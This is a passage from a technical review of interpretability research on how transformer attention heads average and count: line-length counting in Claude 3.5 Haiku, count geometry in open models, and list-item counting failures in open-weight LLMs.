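The follow-up work on positional kernels extends part of the analysis to later layers. There the position vectors are no longer simply added to the tokens, so estimating the kernels requires averaging a head's key vectors at each position over about 500 texts. The kernels still fall into the same three types: local, slowly decaying and nearly even. Many second-layer heads have a fixed positional pattern that barely depends on content, which suggests that they average more of what the first layer computed.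 This could help by smoothing out errors in individual first-layer neurons.

However, a fixed pattern explains less in these layers, because a second-layer head could be averaging word pairs that the first layer has joined, or signals that mark repeated tokens.

Many newer models are harder to analyse because they use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. A head's preference for one token over another can then change with distance, and in principle even alternate between odd and even positions. Gibson took a preliminary look at the Pythia models, which use rotary encoding, and couldn't rule this out. The outlook in the forum post is more optimistic, since heads that mainly use the slowest rotations should be nearly insensitive to position, as summarising requires.

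The fixed averages that Adler and colleagues used avoid the problem because they don't separate position from content. The researchers started from the token embeddings and applied these averages and the model's own MLPs layer by layer, with no fitted parameters. This reproduced how the average vector for each token type changes through the network in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B.

However, an average over a whole corpus can't replace Gibson's account, because it gives only one expected output for each possible current token. The output for "the" would be the same in a London newspaper as in a Texan one, whereas neuron 704 responds to the difference between them. Adler and colleagues also calculate averages within a single text, which is closer to a bag of tokens. They use how far a head departs from its average to measure how much it depends on the particular context. The heads that depart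 most from the corpus average include some that track position or content.

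## Character counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The six contextual heads in GPT-2 small average vectors that reflect which words have occurred recently. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a former Anthropic production model, some heads seem to average a simpler property of recent tokens, their length in characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how the model turns these averages into a count and uses it to determine where a line of text should end.

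Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a newline token whenever the next word wouldn't fit. Its input is a sequence of token numbers, which don't indicate how many characters each token has. Suppose the earlier lines suggest a limit of 50 characters and the current line reads:

`element with atomic number 13, also called`

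This line has 42 characters so far. The next word, "aluminum", takes nine characters including the space and would bring the line to 51, so the correct prediction is a newline. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin" and the line would reach only 46. The correct prediction depends on the length of the current line, the width of the earlier lines and the length of a word the model has not yet written.

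The researchers removed all the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

### Why the count lies on a curve

The character count at a token is the number of characters since the last newline, including the token itself. Gurnee and colleagues first fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the residual stream's coordinates, to predict this count. After layer 1 (the second layer, as numbering starts at 0), the probe explained 98.5% of the variance.

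The researchers averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance, although the previous result might suggest that the model stores the count as a single number. In three of those dimensions, the curve looks like a helix, the shape of a corkscrew.

On a curve, the vectors for different counts can have similar lengths and still point in different directions. If each count were instead a point on a straight ray from the origin, with a minimum spacing between neighbours, the vector for 150 would have to be about 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Layer normalisation, which rescales vectors, would then remove most of the differences between them.

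Curves also let a head compare two counts. An attention score is a product of a query and a key. If the character count and the line width were single numbers, a count of 40 would give a score proportional to 2,000 for a width of 50 and 4,000 for a width of 100, so the score would be higher for the line with more room left. With curves, a head can rotate one set of vectors relative to the other so that the score peaks when the counts differ by a particular amount.

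The representation is approximate. Gurnee and colleagues also trained 150 probes, one for each possible count, and the probes' predictions after layer 1 had a root mean squared error of 5 characters.

### How attention to a newline measures distance

The paper introduces the counting heads with a simplified head that keeps all its attention on the previous newline at the start of a line. Each later token then takes a fixed share α of the attention away from the newline. The newline's value vector is zero, and every other token's value is its length ℓ in characters times a fixed vector v. After *j* tokens,

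weight on the newline = 1 − αj

output = α × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓⱼ) × v

The tokens take attention weight from the newline rather than from one another, so the head computes a sum proportional to the character count. The newline serves as a reference, like the BOS token in a RASP program. The head runs out of weight after 1/α tokens, so it can sum over at most 20 tokens if α is 1/20.

A sink with a fixed score wouldn't have quite this effect, because the softmax would reduce each token's share of attention as the line grew. To keep that share at 1/20, the newline must have 19 times the weight of an ordinary token after one token but only 10 times after ten, so its score has to fall with distance.

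Unlike this simplified head, each counting head in Haiku attends only to the newline for the first *s* tokens of a line, according to Gurnee and colleagues. It then begins to spread its attention over recent tokens, up to a maximum of *r*. The values of *s* and *r* differ between heads.

The newline's value vector is not zero in these heads. Attention on the newline means that the line is still short, and the OV circuit turns that into an estimate, using an average token length of about 4 characters:

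all attention on the newline: about s × 4 characters

no attention on the newline: about (s + r) × 4 characters

The head then adjusts the estimate according to the lengths of the tokens it attends to. The number of tokens alone is a poor guide, since eight tokens of three characters make a line of 24 characters and eight tokens of seven make a line of 56. The head's output shifts towards higher counts if the attended tokens are longer than average and towards lower counts if they are shorter.

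### One head on one line

Consider a head with *s* = 4 and *r* = 4. After the fourth token, a quarter of the head's attention moves from the newline to each new token until the newline has none left. From then on, the last four tokens have a quarter each. Let the newline contribute an estimate of 4 × 4 = 16, and let a token of length ℓ contribute 16 + 4ℓ, which is 32 for a token of average length. The head's estimate is the mean of these contributions, weighted by attention.

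The line below follows an earlier newline, and each word (with the space before it) is one token:

| Token | True count | Weight on the newline | Head's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| score | 10 | 1 | 16 |
| and | 14 | 1 | 16 |
| seven | 20 | 1 | 16 |
| years | 26 | 0.75 | 22 |
| ago | 30 | 0.50 | 26 |
| our | 34 | 0.25 | 30 |
| fathers | 42 | 0 | 38 |
| brought | 50 | 0 | 40 |
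| forth | 56 | 0 | 42 |
| on | 59 | 0 | 41 |

At "ago", for example, the newline has half the weight and a value of 16. "Years" has a quarter of the weight and a value of 16 + 24 = 40, and "ago" has the remaining quarter and a value of 16 + 16 = 32. The weighted mean is 8 + 10 + 8 = 26.

From "years" to "fathers", the estimate rises by the length of each new token. It stays 4 too low because the first four tokens have 20 characters instead of the expected 16. After that, every new token displaces an old one, and the head outputs 16 plus the length of the last four tokens. At "on", the estimate falls although the line has grown. This head can track the count only between the fourth and eighth tokens.

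The numbers in this example are illustrative, but one of Haiku's heads, L0H1 (head 1 in layer 0), is similar. It attends to the newline for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over roughly the previous four to eight. A real head doesn't output a single number. Its output raises the readings of some of the 150 probes and lowers others:

- With all its attention on the newline, L0H1 promotes counts of 5 to 20 and suppresses counts of 30 to 80.
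- With no attention on the newline, its default is a count of about 40, or eight tokens of five characters.
- If the attended tokens have fewer than four characters, it promotes counts of 10 to 35 and suppresses those above 40. Tokens of five or more characters have the opposite effect.

When only part of the attention is on the newline, the output is a blend of these cases. (The average token length isn't quite consistent in the paper, which uses 4 in the general rule, 4.5 as the measured mean and 5 in this example.)

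Once the newline no longer receives attention, L0H1 averages vectors that depend only on the attended tokens, as the contextual heads in GPT-2 small do. The average isn't perfectly even, since most of the counting heads give longer tokens more attention. This may help with counting, because how much attention shifts away from the newline then depends partly on the number of characters, not only on the number of tokens.

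### Several heads for one curve

Each head is informative about only part of a line, so the model needs several heads with different offsets. It also needs them to produce the curve, because a layer-0 head's output varies almost entirely along one direction and can't bend. Suppose one head's output grows from 0 to 1 along one axis as the count rises from 0 to 20, and another head's output does the same along a perpendicular axis as the count rises from 20 to 40. Their sum moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), a path with a corner that neither head could produce alone. More heads with overlapping ranges make the path smoother.

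Gurnee and colleagues predicted the character count from the heads' combined output by choosing the count whose probe gave the highest reading. Predictions from five heads in layer 0 had an R² of 0.93, and predictions from eleven heads in the first two layers had an R² of 0.97. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, these scores would correspond to typical errors of about 11 and 7.5 characters. The actual errors were probably somewhat smaller, because short lines made low counts more common.

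The detailed plots show four of the five layer-0 heads. They leave out a head that attends to the previous token, presumably the fifth head, so the sink-and-spread pattern may not describe all five.

Heads in layer 1 also respond to token length, but they can use the rough count that layer 0 has already written at each position. Their outputs are therefore curved from the start, and they make the count more precise. They are not strictly averaging heads, because the vectors they combine already contain information about the preceding text.

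The account does not explain how the MLPs contribute to the count representation. Attention affected that representation about four times as much as the MLPs did, which justifies concentrating on attention, but the MLPs' effect is not negligible.

The model seems to use a similar method to measure the widths of earlier lines, which it stores at the newline tokens. Some of the heads are different, probably because a head that uses the previous newline as a sink has to behave differently when the current token is a newline too. Gurnee and colleagues didn't study how the model combines the widths of several lines. The model might use the largest width or an average that favours recent lines.

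### From the count to the line break

The heads that use the count, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, attend more selectively. They compare the current character count with the line width stored at the previous newline, and they attend strongly to that newline when the count is slightly below the width.

The mechanism becomes visible when a boundary head's query and key weights are applied to the probes for character count and line width. Before this step, the probe for a count and the probe for the matching width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the similarity was close to 1 for pairs whose width was slightly larger than the count. The head can therefore detect the end of a line at any width.

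One boundary head isn't enough here either. For example, one head produced similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Other heads in the same layer have different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs separates the two cases.

Near the end of the network, the model combines the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word. These quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, a boundary derived from the average vectors predicted newlines with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

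### What the interventions tested

Gurnee and colleagues tested the count by setting the main directions of the count curve to zero in a single early layer. The loss rose sharply only where the next token was a newline. As a control, they removed randomly chosen directions instead.

They also replaced the count in the "aluminum" example. At the last two tokens, in three adjacent early layers, they subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average vector for a different one. Changing only the six dimensions of the count curve was enough to change the model's prediction about the line break. Similar experiments on the number of characters remaining also changed the predictions.

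This is good evidence that the model uses both quantities. But the experiments alter the count after the heads have computed it, so they don't show how the heads compute it.

The evidence for the sink-and-spread rule comes from two analyses. The researchers averaged each head's attention to the newline at every distance from it. They also multiplied the average embedding for each token length by the head's OV weights and compared the result with the count probes. A direct test would shift one head's attention from the newline to later tokens and check whether the model's count changes by the predicted amount.

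The researchers needed the curve to interpret the averages that the heads compute with diffuse attention. They first tried probes and interventions alone, and made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They then used a dictionary of 10 million sparse features of the model's activations, and found the curve through features that responded to particular ranges of counts.

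### Code delimiters that mislead the count

The researchers also looked for inputs that would mislead the heads. On a wider range of text, they noticed that some heads that usually attend from one newline to the previous one attended instead to `@@` in git diffs, which list changes to source code. There, `@@` can mark a place other than the newline where a line count should start.

They inserted `@@` into the "aluminum" example without changing the line length. The heads now gave it some of their attention, and the insertion disrupted the model's newline prediction. For comparison, they tried 180 two-character sequences at the same positions. Most moderately lowered the probability of a newline from its original 0.79, and a newline usually remained the top prediction. A few, mostly code symbols or delimiters such as `>>`, `}}` and `||`, had a much larger effect. Many of these also changed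 the heads' attention substantially.

The correlation might also arise because code symbols make the model less inclined to expect wrapped prose. A further experiment makes this explanation less likely. When the model was asked directly which of two lines was shorter, `@@` affected its answer, which depended on the length of the text after the symbol, as we would expect if the count restarted there.

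These results support the idea that the model measures length from a reference token, but they are weaker evidence for the particular values of *s* and *r*. The heads also attend from newlines, so they probably measure the widths of completed lines rather than the count within the current line.

### A line-width head with other functions

A later study at Anthropic examined one of the line-width heads on ordinary text. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, present a tool for viewing a head's attention and outputs over a large sample of data. The line-width head attends from each newline to the previous one, and computes the width with help from counting heads in the layer before. But it also has two functions that seem unrelated to line breaks:

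- The tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first.
- It splits long words such as "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head often attends from the later piece to the earlier one.

These three behaviours account for most of the examples the researchers inspected. They also formed separate clusters when the researchers plotted the main directions of variation in the head's queries, keys and outputs. Luger and colleagues treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, because clusters that look distinct may not affect the attention scores. A more direct test would be to split the head into three, one for each behaviour, and check whether together they reproduce the original.

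Even the description of one behaviour was incomplete. When the researchers tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, although the attention patterns and the features involved had suggested that it handles all years from 1000 to 1999.

A single head can combine such functions without the results interfering in later layers, since it can write each result in a different direction. An explanation of what the head does on wrapped prose can therefore be correct and still miss most of what it does on other text. Explanations of the counting heads may have the same gap, since the researchers averaged those heads' attention over wrapped text.

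### Looking for the curve in open models

Several groups have looked for similar geometry in models with public weights. They mostly studied how the models represent or use a count, so their work provides little evidence about whether other models have sink-and-spread heads.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and fitted a linear probe for the character count at every layer:

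| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Layer with the best probe | Probe R² | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all sizes) | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (all sizes) | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |

The last column gives the variance among the average vectors for each count. Most of these models have a smooth, ordered curve, as Haiku does. However, the count is easiest to read in later layers. In every model except GPT-2, three dimensions capture 94% to 98% of the variance, about as much as six did in Haiku. The comparison isn't exact, because T-Tech used a single line width and the Anthropic researchers used many.

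Model size doesn't explain which models can do the task. Pythia-410m did far better than the largest GPT-2 model, which has several times as many parameters. T-Tech suggests that exposure to formatted text matters more. This is plausible but untested, since the two families also differ in other ways. Good predictions don't require a good linear probe either. The Gemma 3 models predicted newlines well, although the probe for Gemma-3-4B explained only about half of the variance.

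T-Tech also found that the helix completes a turn about every 155 positions in three of the models, close to the line width of 150. That period may come from the method, which finds the main directions of variation along a smooth curve, rather than from the models counting in cycles of that length. Such directions often trace about one wave over whatever range is measured. Researchers would need to test other line widths to tell which explanation is right.

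T-Tech's results are correlational. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) added an intervention in Llama 3.1 8B. The best probe was again at layer 5, and three dimensions captured 96.8% of the variance, almost exactly T-Tech's figure. Removing those dimensions greatly increased the model's line-break errors, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

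They then tested whether a cleaner helix would improve the predictions. They fine-tuned one copy of the model to predict line breaks, and another to move its layer-5 vectors closer to an ideal helix, without training its outputs. They also copied just the helix coordinates from a fine-tuned model into the original.

| Model | Fit to the ideal helix (R²) | Average error in characters |
|---|---|---|
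| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Trained on line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Trained only on the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |
| Original with helix coordinates from either trained model | – | 12.9 |

Todd and colleagues regard the success of the helix training as support for the earlier account of the geometry. The last row limits this support, because nearly all of the improvement came from changes outside the helix coordinates, and the model with the lowest error had a helix only slightly cleaner than the original's. The removal experiment shows that the model depends on the helix dimensions, but the helix's precision doesn't seem to limit the model's accuracy.

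In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari tracked how such a curve forms during training. A small transformer that learned to break lines at a fixed width improved abruptly at about the time an ordered curve for the character count appeared.

Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a much larger model, has heads similar to the boundary heads. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked it to write sentences with a given number of words. Three heads in layer 18 attended back to the requested length, each most strongly at a different stage of the sentence.

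The same heads were involved when the model had to infer a length from repeated strings. The model stored each string's length at the closing delimiter. When the researchers replaced the activations at the delimiters with those from shorter strings, the model usually ended the next string at about the shorter length. The heads' queries and keys also formed aligned curves for position and target length, as in Haiku. This isn't an independent replication, because two of the three authors had worked on the Haiku study. The evidence also concerns heads that use a count, not those that compute it.

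The evidence for other kinds of count is more mixed. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied bracket depth, indentation, table positions and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. For bracket depth and table columns, a single dimension captured more than 90% of the variance among the averages. Indentation needed two or three dimensions, and the size of numbers needed four or five, with no clear order.

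Bassi and Tomar suggest that a simple curve forms when a quantity depends directly on the current token. They count bracket depth as such a quantity, although the same open bracket can occur at any depth, so the model has to get the depth from the preceding text. In the smaller Gemma model, the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 were almost identical and only depth 0 stood out, so the single dimension may mostly separate text outside brackets from text inside them. The probes for depth were right only 53% to 57% of the time on new data. Replacing the main directions reduced the probes' accuracy for all four quantities, but Bassi and Tomar didn't test whether it changed the models' predictions.

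## Counting listed items in open-weight language models

The heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku measure the length of a line without a request for a number, whereas here a user lists some items and the model has to output how many there are. An averaging head at the answer position could help to count the items with a reference token, as selector width does in RASP. The model could also update a running count at each item, so that the answer position only needs to attend to the last one. Or it could write out the items and retrieve them one at a time. Researchers have found evidence for each method in open-weight models, though the evidence for averaging is the least complete.

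### Ten apples in a row

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave five small instruction-tuned models lists of ten words, each of them a single token. One prompt repeats "apple" ten times. Another replaces one apple with "banana", so the correct number of apples is nine. A third lists ten different words. The models always output their most likely token, so each prompt has a single answer:

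| Model | Ten apples, spaces | Ten apples, commas | Nine apples and a banana, spaces | Ten different words, spaces | Attention entropy (ten apples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 2.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 10 | 8 | 11 | 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 2.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 2.13 |

The wrong answers do not come from attention collapsing onto a few of the identical words. Venkatesh measured the entropy of the attention from the last token of the prompt to the ten listed words, averaged over all layers. An even spread would give ln 10, or about 2.30. The measured values were 2.04 to 2.17, which correspond to an even spread over 7.7 to 8.8 words. The entropy also has no clear relationship with success, since the lowest value belongs to a model that counted ten apples correctly.

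This is weak evidence about how the models count, because an average over whole layers can hide the heads that matter. If 31 heads in a layer spread their attention evenly over ten apples and the 32nd attends to only one, the mean entropy is still 2.23. Few heads may be involved. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which processes images as well as text, while it counted dots. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output for an image with a different number of dots. Only 43 of the 784 heads had a noticeable effect on the answer.

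Venkatesh's measurement also excludes the tokens needed to detect an average. In the first layer, the mean over identical apples is the same for three as for ten, so the count can only come from how attention divides between the apples and the other tokens. Venkatesh left out those other tokens, including BOS, and measured only how the remaining attention was spread. If that attention were spread evenly over ten apples, the entropy would be 2.30 whether BOS received 9% of the attention or 99%.

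### Does the probe read the count or the length?

Venkatesh then fitted linear probes to the residual stream at the last token, using 13 prompts with 3 to 15 apples. For each prompt, a probe fitted to the other 12 predicted the count. In Llama-3.2-1B, which answers 8 for ten apples, the probes had an R² above 0.99 in the early layers and 0.997 in the layer where the wrong answer appears. At the embedding layer, R² was −0.17, the score for always guessing the mean of the other 12 counts, as expected when the last token is the same in every prompt.

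Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the count correctly but fails to output it. However, each additional apple adds one token to the prompt, so a probe that measured prompt length would do just as well. A single head with uniform attention can compute the length, as in RASP, so the probes could succeed from the first layer on even if no head distinguishes apples from the rest of the prompt.

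Adding a varying amount of text to the instructions would separate the apple count from length. The banana prompt would too, since a probe for apples should read 9 and a probe for length should read 10. Venkatesh reports neither test. Che and colleagues similarly warn that on simple synthetic pictures, a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy even before the model has processed the input.

### What the late MLP overwrites

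To find where the wrong answer comes from, Venkatesh used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a vector from an earlier layer and shows which token scores highest. In Llama-3.2-1B, the highest-scoring number before layer 14 is 12. It is still 12 after that layer's attention, and the MLP then changes it to 8. In all three models that miscount ten apples, an MLP at about 85% to 93% of the network's depth determines the wrong answer.

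Venkatesh describes this as an MLP overwriting a correct count. But the leading number before layer 14 was 12 in every test from 7 to 15 apples, so the logit lens doesn't show a correct count there for the MLP to overwrite. For ten apples, the correct answer was among the top five candidates but not first.

Disabling the MLP is a better test. Venkatesh set its output to zero in the 1B model. In the 3B model, Venkatesh tried both zero and the MLP's average output on lists of different words:

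| Number of apples | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, normal | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 14 MLP set to zero | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 26 MLP set to zero | 8 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 26 MLP set to its average | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

In the 1B model, the intervention never produces the correct count, and it makes the one correct answer wrong. Removing the MLP changes the output but doesn't reveal a count that the model could otherwise report. The last row is stronger evidence of such a count, because the 3B model's answers rise with the number of apples and are never off by more than one. That model does seem to have an approximate count that this MLP normally obscures. Venkatesh didn't disable any attention heads, so these results don't show how the model obtained the count.

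### Errors that differ between models

If a late MLP generally caused counting failures, the same repair should work in other models. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven larger instruction-tuned models: three sizes of Qwen 2.5, a reasoning model derived from Qwen, Gemma 2 27B, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. All seven received the same 1,300 prompts, with lists of 3 to 15 items. The lists contained common English words, rare words, words in other languages or random strings.

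On lists of common words, accuracy ranged from 30% for OLMo to 86% for Qwen 72B, and the pattern of errors differed between models. Qwen 32B counted every list of ten correctly but only 5% of the lists of eleven, usually answering 12 instead. Gemma 27B also tended to replace odd numbers with even ones. Llama's wrong answers were almost always too low, and OLMo's clustered around a few numbers such as 8, 9 and 11. Limited precision in an average would make errors more frequent as lists get longer, but it wouldn't make eleven items so much harder to count than both ten and twelve.

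All seven models did better on random strings than on common words, even though the strings had about four times as many tokens per item. So the models can't simply be estimating the count from prompt length.

However, the probes may measure a list's length in tokens rather than its number of items, because the main probe results come from lists of common words, where the two rise almost in step. When a model gave a wrong answer, the probe still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Training a probe on common words and testing it on random strings could tell count and length apart. Ait Hou and colleagues tried such transfers only with Qwen 32B, so the probes for the other six models could be measuring either one.

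They also trained a probe on lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. Its average predictions levelled off at about 9.9. If the model represented either count or length along a straight direction, the predictions would have kept rising. A probe trained on part of the curve that Gurnee and colleagues found in Haiku might level off in the same way, because a direction fitted to one part of a curve need not follow the next part.

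The repair did not transfer well. Reversing and halving the output of a late MLP corrected 20% of the errors on odd-length lists in Qwen 32B and 25% in Qwen 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 27B, which makes similar errors. Even in Qwen 32B, the change fixed 84 answers but made 182 correct answers wrong. Ait Hou and colleagues didn't analyse individual attention heads, so their results constrain an averaging explanation but don't test it.

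### Letters inside a word

An averaging head is less able to help a model count the *p*s in "apple". If the word is a single token, there is nothing to average over, and the model has to get the spelling from that token's vector. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied this task in 12 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using 10,000 prompts in which the correct answer was equally often 1, 2 or 3.

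Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma mostly answered 1, while Llama divided its answers almost evenly among the three numbers. Datta and colleagues still report that linear probes could find information about letter counts in early and middle layers. They trained and tested the probes on different words, which prevents memorisation, but the probes could still have relied on word length, because a word with three *i*s is usually longer than a word with one.

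Datta and colleagues also copied activations from one prompt into another, and found no attention heads that specialised in passing on information about letters. They did find a few late components, mostly MLPs, that lowered the correct answer's score relative to the others. They interpret this as the model suppressing a count it has already computed. A strong preference for answering 1 would produce much the same result, since it would lower the scores of 2 and 3 whether or not earlier layers had computed the count.

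Other researchers attribute counting errors to the final step, which converts internal vectors into output tokens. *The Unembedding Bottleneck* (Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues) traces failures on single-digit counts to the geometry of that step. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that process images.

### A running count along the list

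In two studies, Hasani and colleagues found evidence that models count as they go through a list. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2026), the first of the two, tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters on lists of one to nine fruits. To read the count at a single token, the researchers copied the token's activation into an otherwise blank counting prompt and checked which number the model produced. This method, which they call CountScope, has an advantage over a linear probe because the model itself, rather than a newly trained classifier, converts the activation into a number.

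They also tested whether later items continue from an earlier count. For example, the activations of the last two items in a list of five might replace those of the first two items in a list of four. If the model continued from the copied count, it would reach 5 at the second item, and the two remaining items would bring it to 7. If each item instead counted the fruits before it by averaging, the copied activations would still represent two fruits and the answer would stay at 4.

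When the question came before the list, the answer predicted by continued counting had an average probability of 0.70 in Llama 3 and 0.82 in Qwen2.5. This is the strongest evidence here against averaging, but the result depends on the setup. With only one copied item, the probabilities were 0.03 and 0.00. With two copied items and the question after the list, they were 0.00 and 0.10. A model may process the list differently when the question hasn't appeared yet.

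In a related test, the final answer often matched the largest running count anywhere in the list. With the question first and two copied items, Llama 3 assigned that count a probability of 0.66, and Qwen2.5 assigned it 0.91. In an ordinary list, the last item has the largest count, so attending to the largest count gives the same result as attending to the last item.

Separators also affect the running count. When Hasani and colleagues removed all the commas from lists of identical fruits and placed the question last, accuracy fell to 19% for Llama 3 but was 97% for Qwen2.5. Venkatesh likewise found that Qwen2.5-7B counted apples separated only by spaces, while the Llama models did not. In images, the count was less closely tied to the last object, and patches of empty background often contained more information about the count than the objects did.

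The second study, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, used longer lists of identical items. In some prompts, vertical bars divided the list into parts, and in some the model had to write intermediate steps. For the divided lists, these steps were the counts for each part:

| Model | Items | Plain list | Plain list, with steps | Divided list | Divided list, with steps |
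|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21–30 | 13% | 11% | 13% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21–30 | 49% | 34% | 5% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21–30 | 70% | 50% | 5% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 91–100 | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91–100 | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

CountScope showed that the running count restarts after each vertical bar. This may explain why dividing the list without writing out steps lowered accuracy so much in several models. For lists of 11 to 30 items, 44% of Llama's wrong answers and 13% of Qwen's equaled the size of the largest part.

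When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the count for a part, its attention in layers 19 to 23 peaked at the last item and last comma of that part, and earlier items received much less. Setting the activations of the last item and comma to zero sharply reduced the probability of the correct count. When the researchers blocked heads one at a time, blocking head 13 in layer 22 affected the partial counts most. This head copies a finished count, so it isn't averaging over the items.

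Head 1, a different head in the same layer, mattered most for the final total. At this stage, attention spreads over the partial counts. If a head averaged partial counts of 7, 4 and 8, it would get about 6.3, and a later layer would have to multiply by three to reach 19. The researchers showed that the total depends on the partial counts by swapping in internal activations from another response, which replaced the 4 with a 6 and changed the model's total from 19 to 21. They didn't test whether head 1 computes a mean.

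They attribute the failures on long plain lists to the number of layers, because they think the count builds up from layer to layer. Averaging wouldn't have this limit, since one head and an MLP can count as many items as numerical precision allows. The evidence for a depth limit is not strong, because the deeper models in the comparison were also larger or newer. Training clearly matters as well, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B has the same architecture as Qwen2.5-7B but counted plain lists of 11 to 20 items with 95% accuracy, compared with 38% for the general model.

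### Heads that spread over scattered records

The results closest to an averaging account come from a task in which the items are scattered through a text rather than listed together. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid records, such as scores for different cities, in long passages of unrelated text and asked models how many records there were. Across 12 groups of models that answered directly, median accuracy in 1,000-token passages was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20.

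They then examined Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on passages of about 10,000 tokens. To find heads that attend to many records at once, they gave each head a broad retrieval score:

score = (share of attention on records) × (effective number of records) / (number of records)

Here the effective number is the exponential of the entropy. Suppose a head splits half its attention among four records in proportions of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The effective number is 3.6, so the head covers 90% of the records and scores 0.45.

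The 32 highest-scoring heads in Qwen covered 81% of the records on average, and the top six in Gemma covered 80%. These figures are high partly because the score selects for coverage, so disabling the heads is a more informative test. The researchers did this on new prompts, at the position where the model writes its answer. The reported count changed by an average of 54.5% of the true count in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers changed it by 4.0% in Qwen and 6.0% in Gemma.

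This establishes that the heads matter and attend broadly, but not that they compute an average from which the model derives the count, because the content of the value vectors is unknown. The heads might average a marker that means "this is a record", in which case the count would have to come from the share of attention on other tokens. They might instead average running counts. The vectors at the end of each record contain a rough index of how many records have appeared so far, and the mean of the indices 1 to N is (N + 1)/2. For eight records the mean is 4.5, and doubling it and subtracting 1 gives 8. In this case, the heads would not be averaging heads in this report's sense, since an index depends on all the text before it.

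An experiment could separate the two explanations by replacing the activations at every record with those from the first. The count should stay about the same if the heads average a marker, but fall if they average indices. In a related test, Shan and colleagues shifted the last record's vector along the direction their probe associated with the index. This didn't reliably raise or lower the answer, but the test used only ten prompts per model, each with three records.

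Hasani and colleagues, by contrast, found that the last items could determine the answer. The difference may come from the tasks. In a short list of fruits, each item is close to the one before it and can continue its count. A running count would be harder to maintain across records hundreds of tokens apart, and Shan and colleagues found that the count was imprecise. When they assigned each record's vector to the index with the closest average vector, the index was correct only 46% of the time in Qwen and 40% in Gemma.

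This also conflicts with the claim that models have the correct count but fail to report it. Part of the conflict comes from the measures, because a probe can follow a count closely and still often miss the exact number. For the same records, linear probes had R² values of 0.91 and 0.83, which would correspond to typical errors of about 0.7 and 1.0 records if the prompts were spread evenly over totals from 1 to 10.

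None of these studies identifies a head whose attention, value vectors and later use have all been tested against an averaging account. A behavioural test can't provide this evidence. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) presents letters one per turn and estimates how much each contributes to the reported count, but an even average and a correct running count would both give every letter the same weight.

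### Retrieving one record at a time

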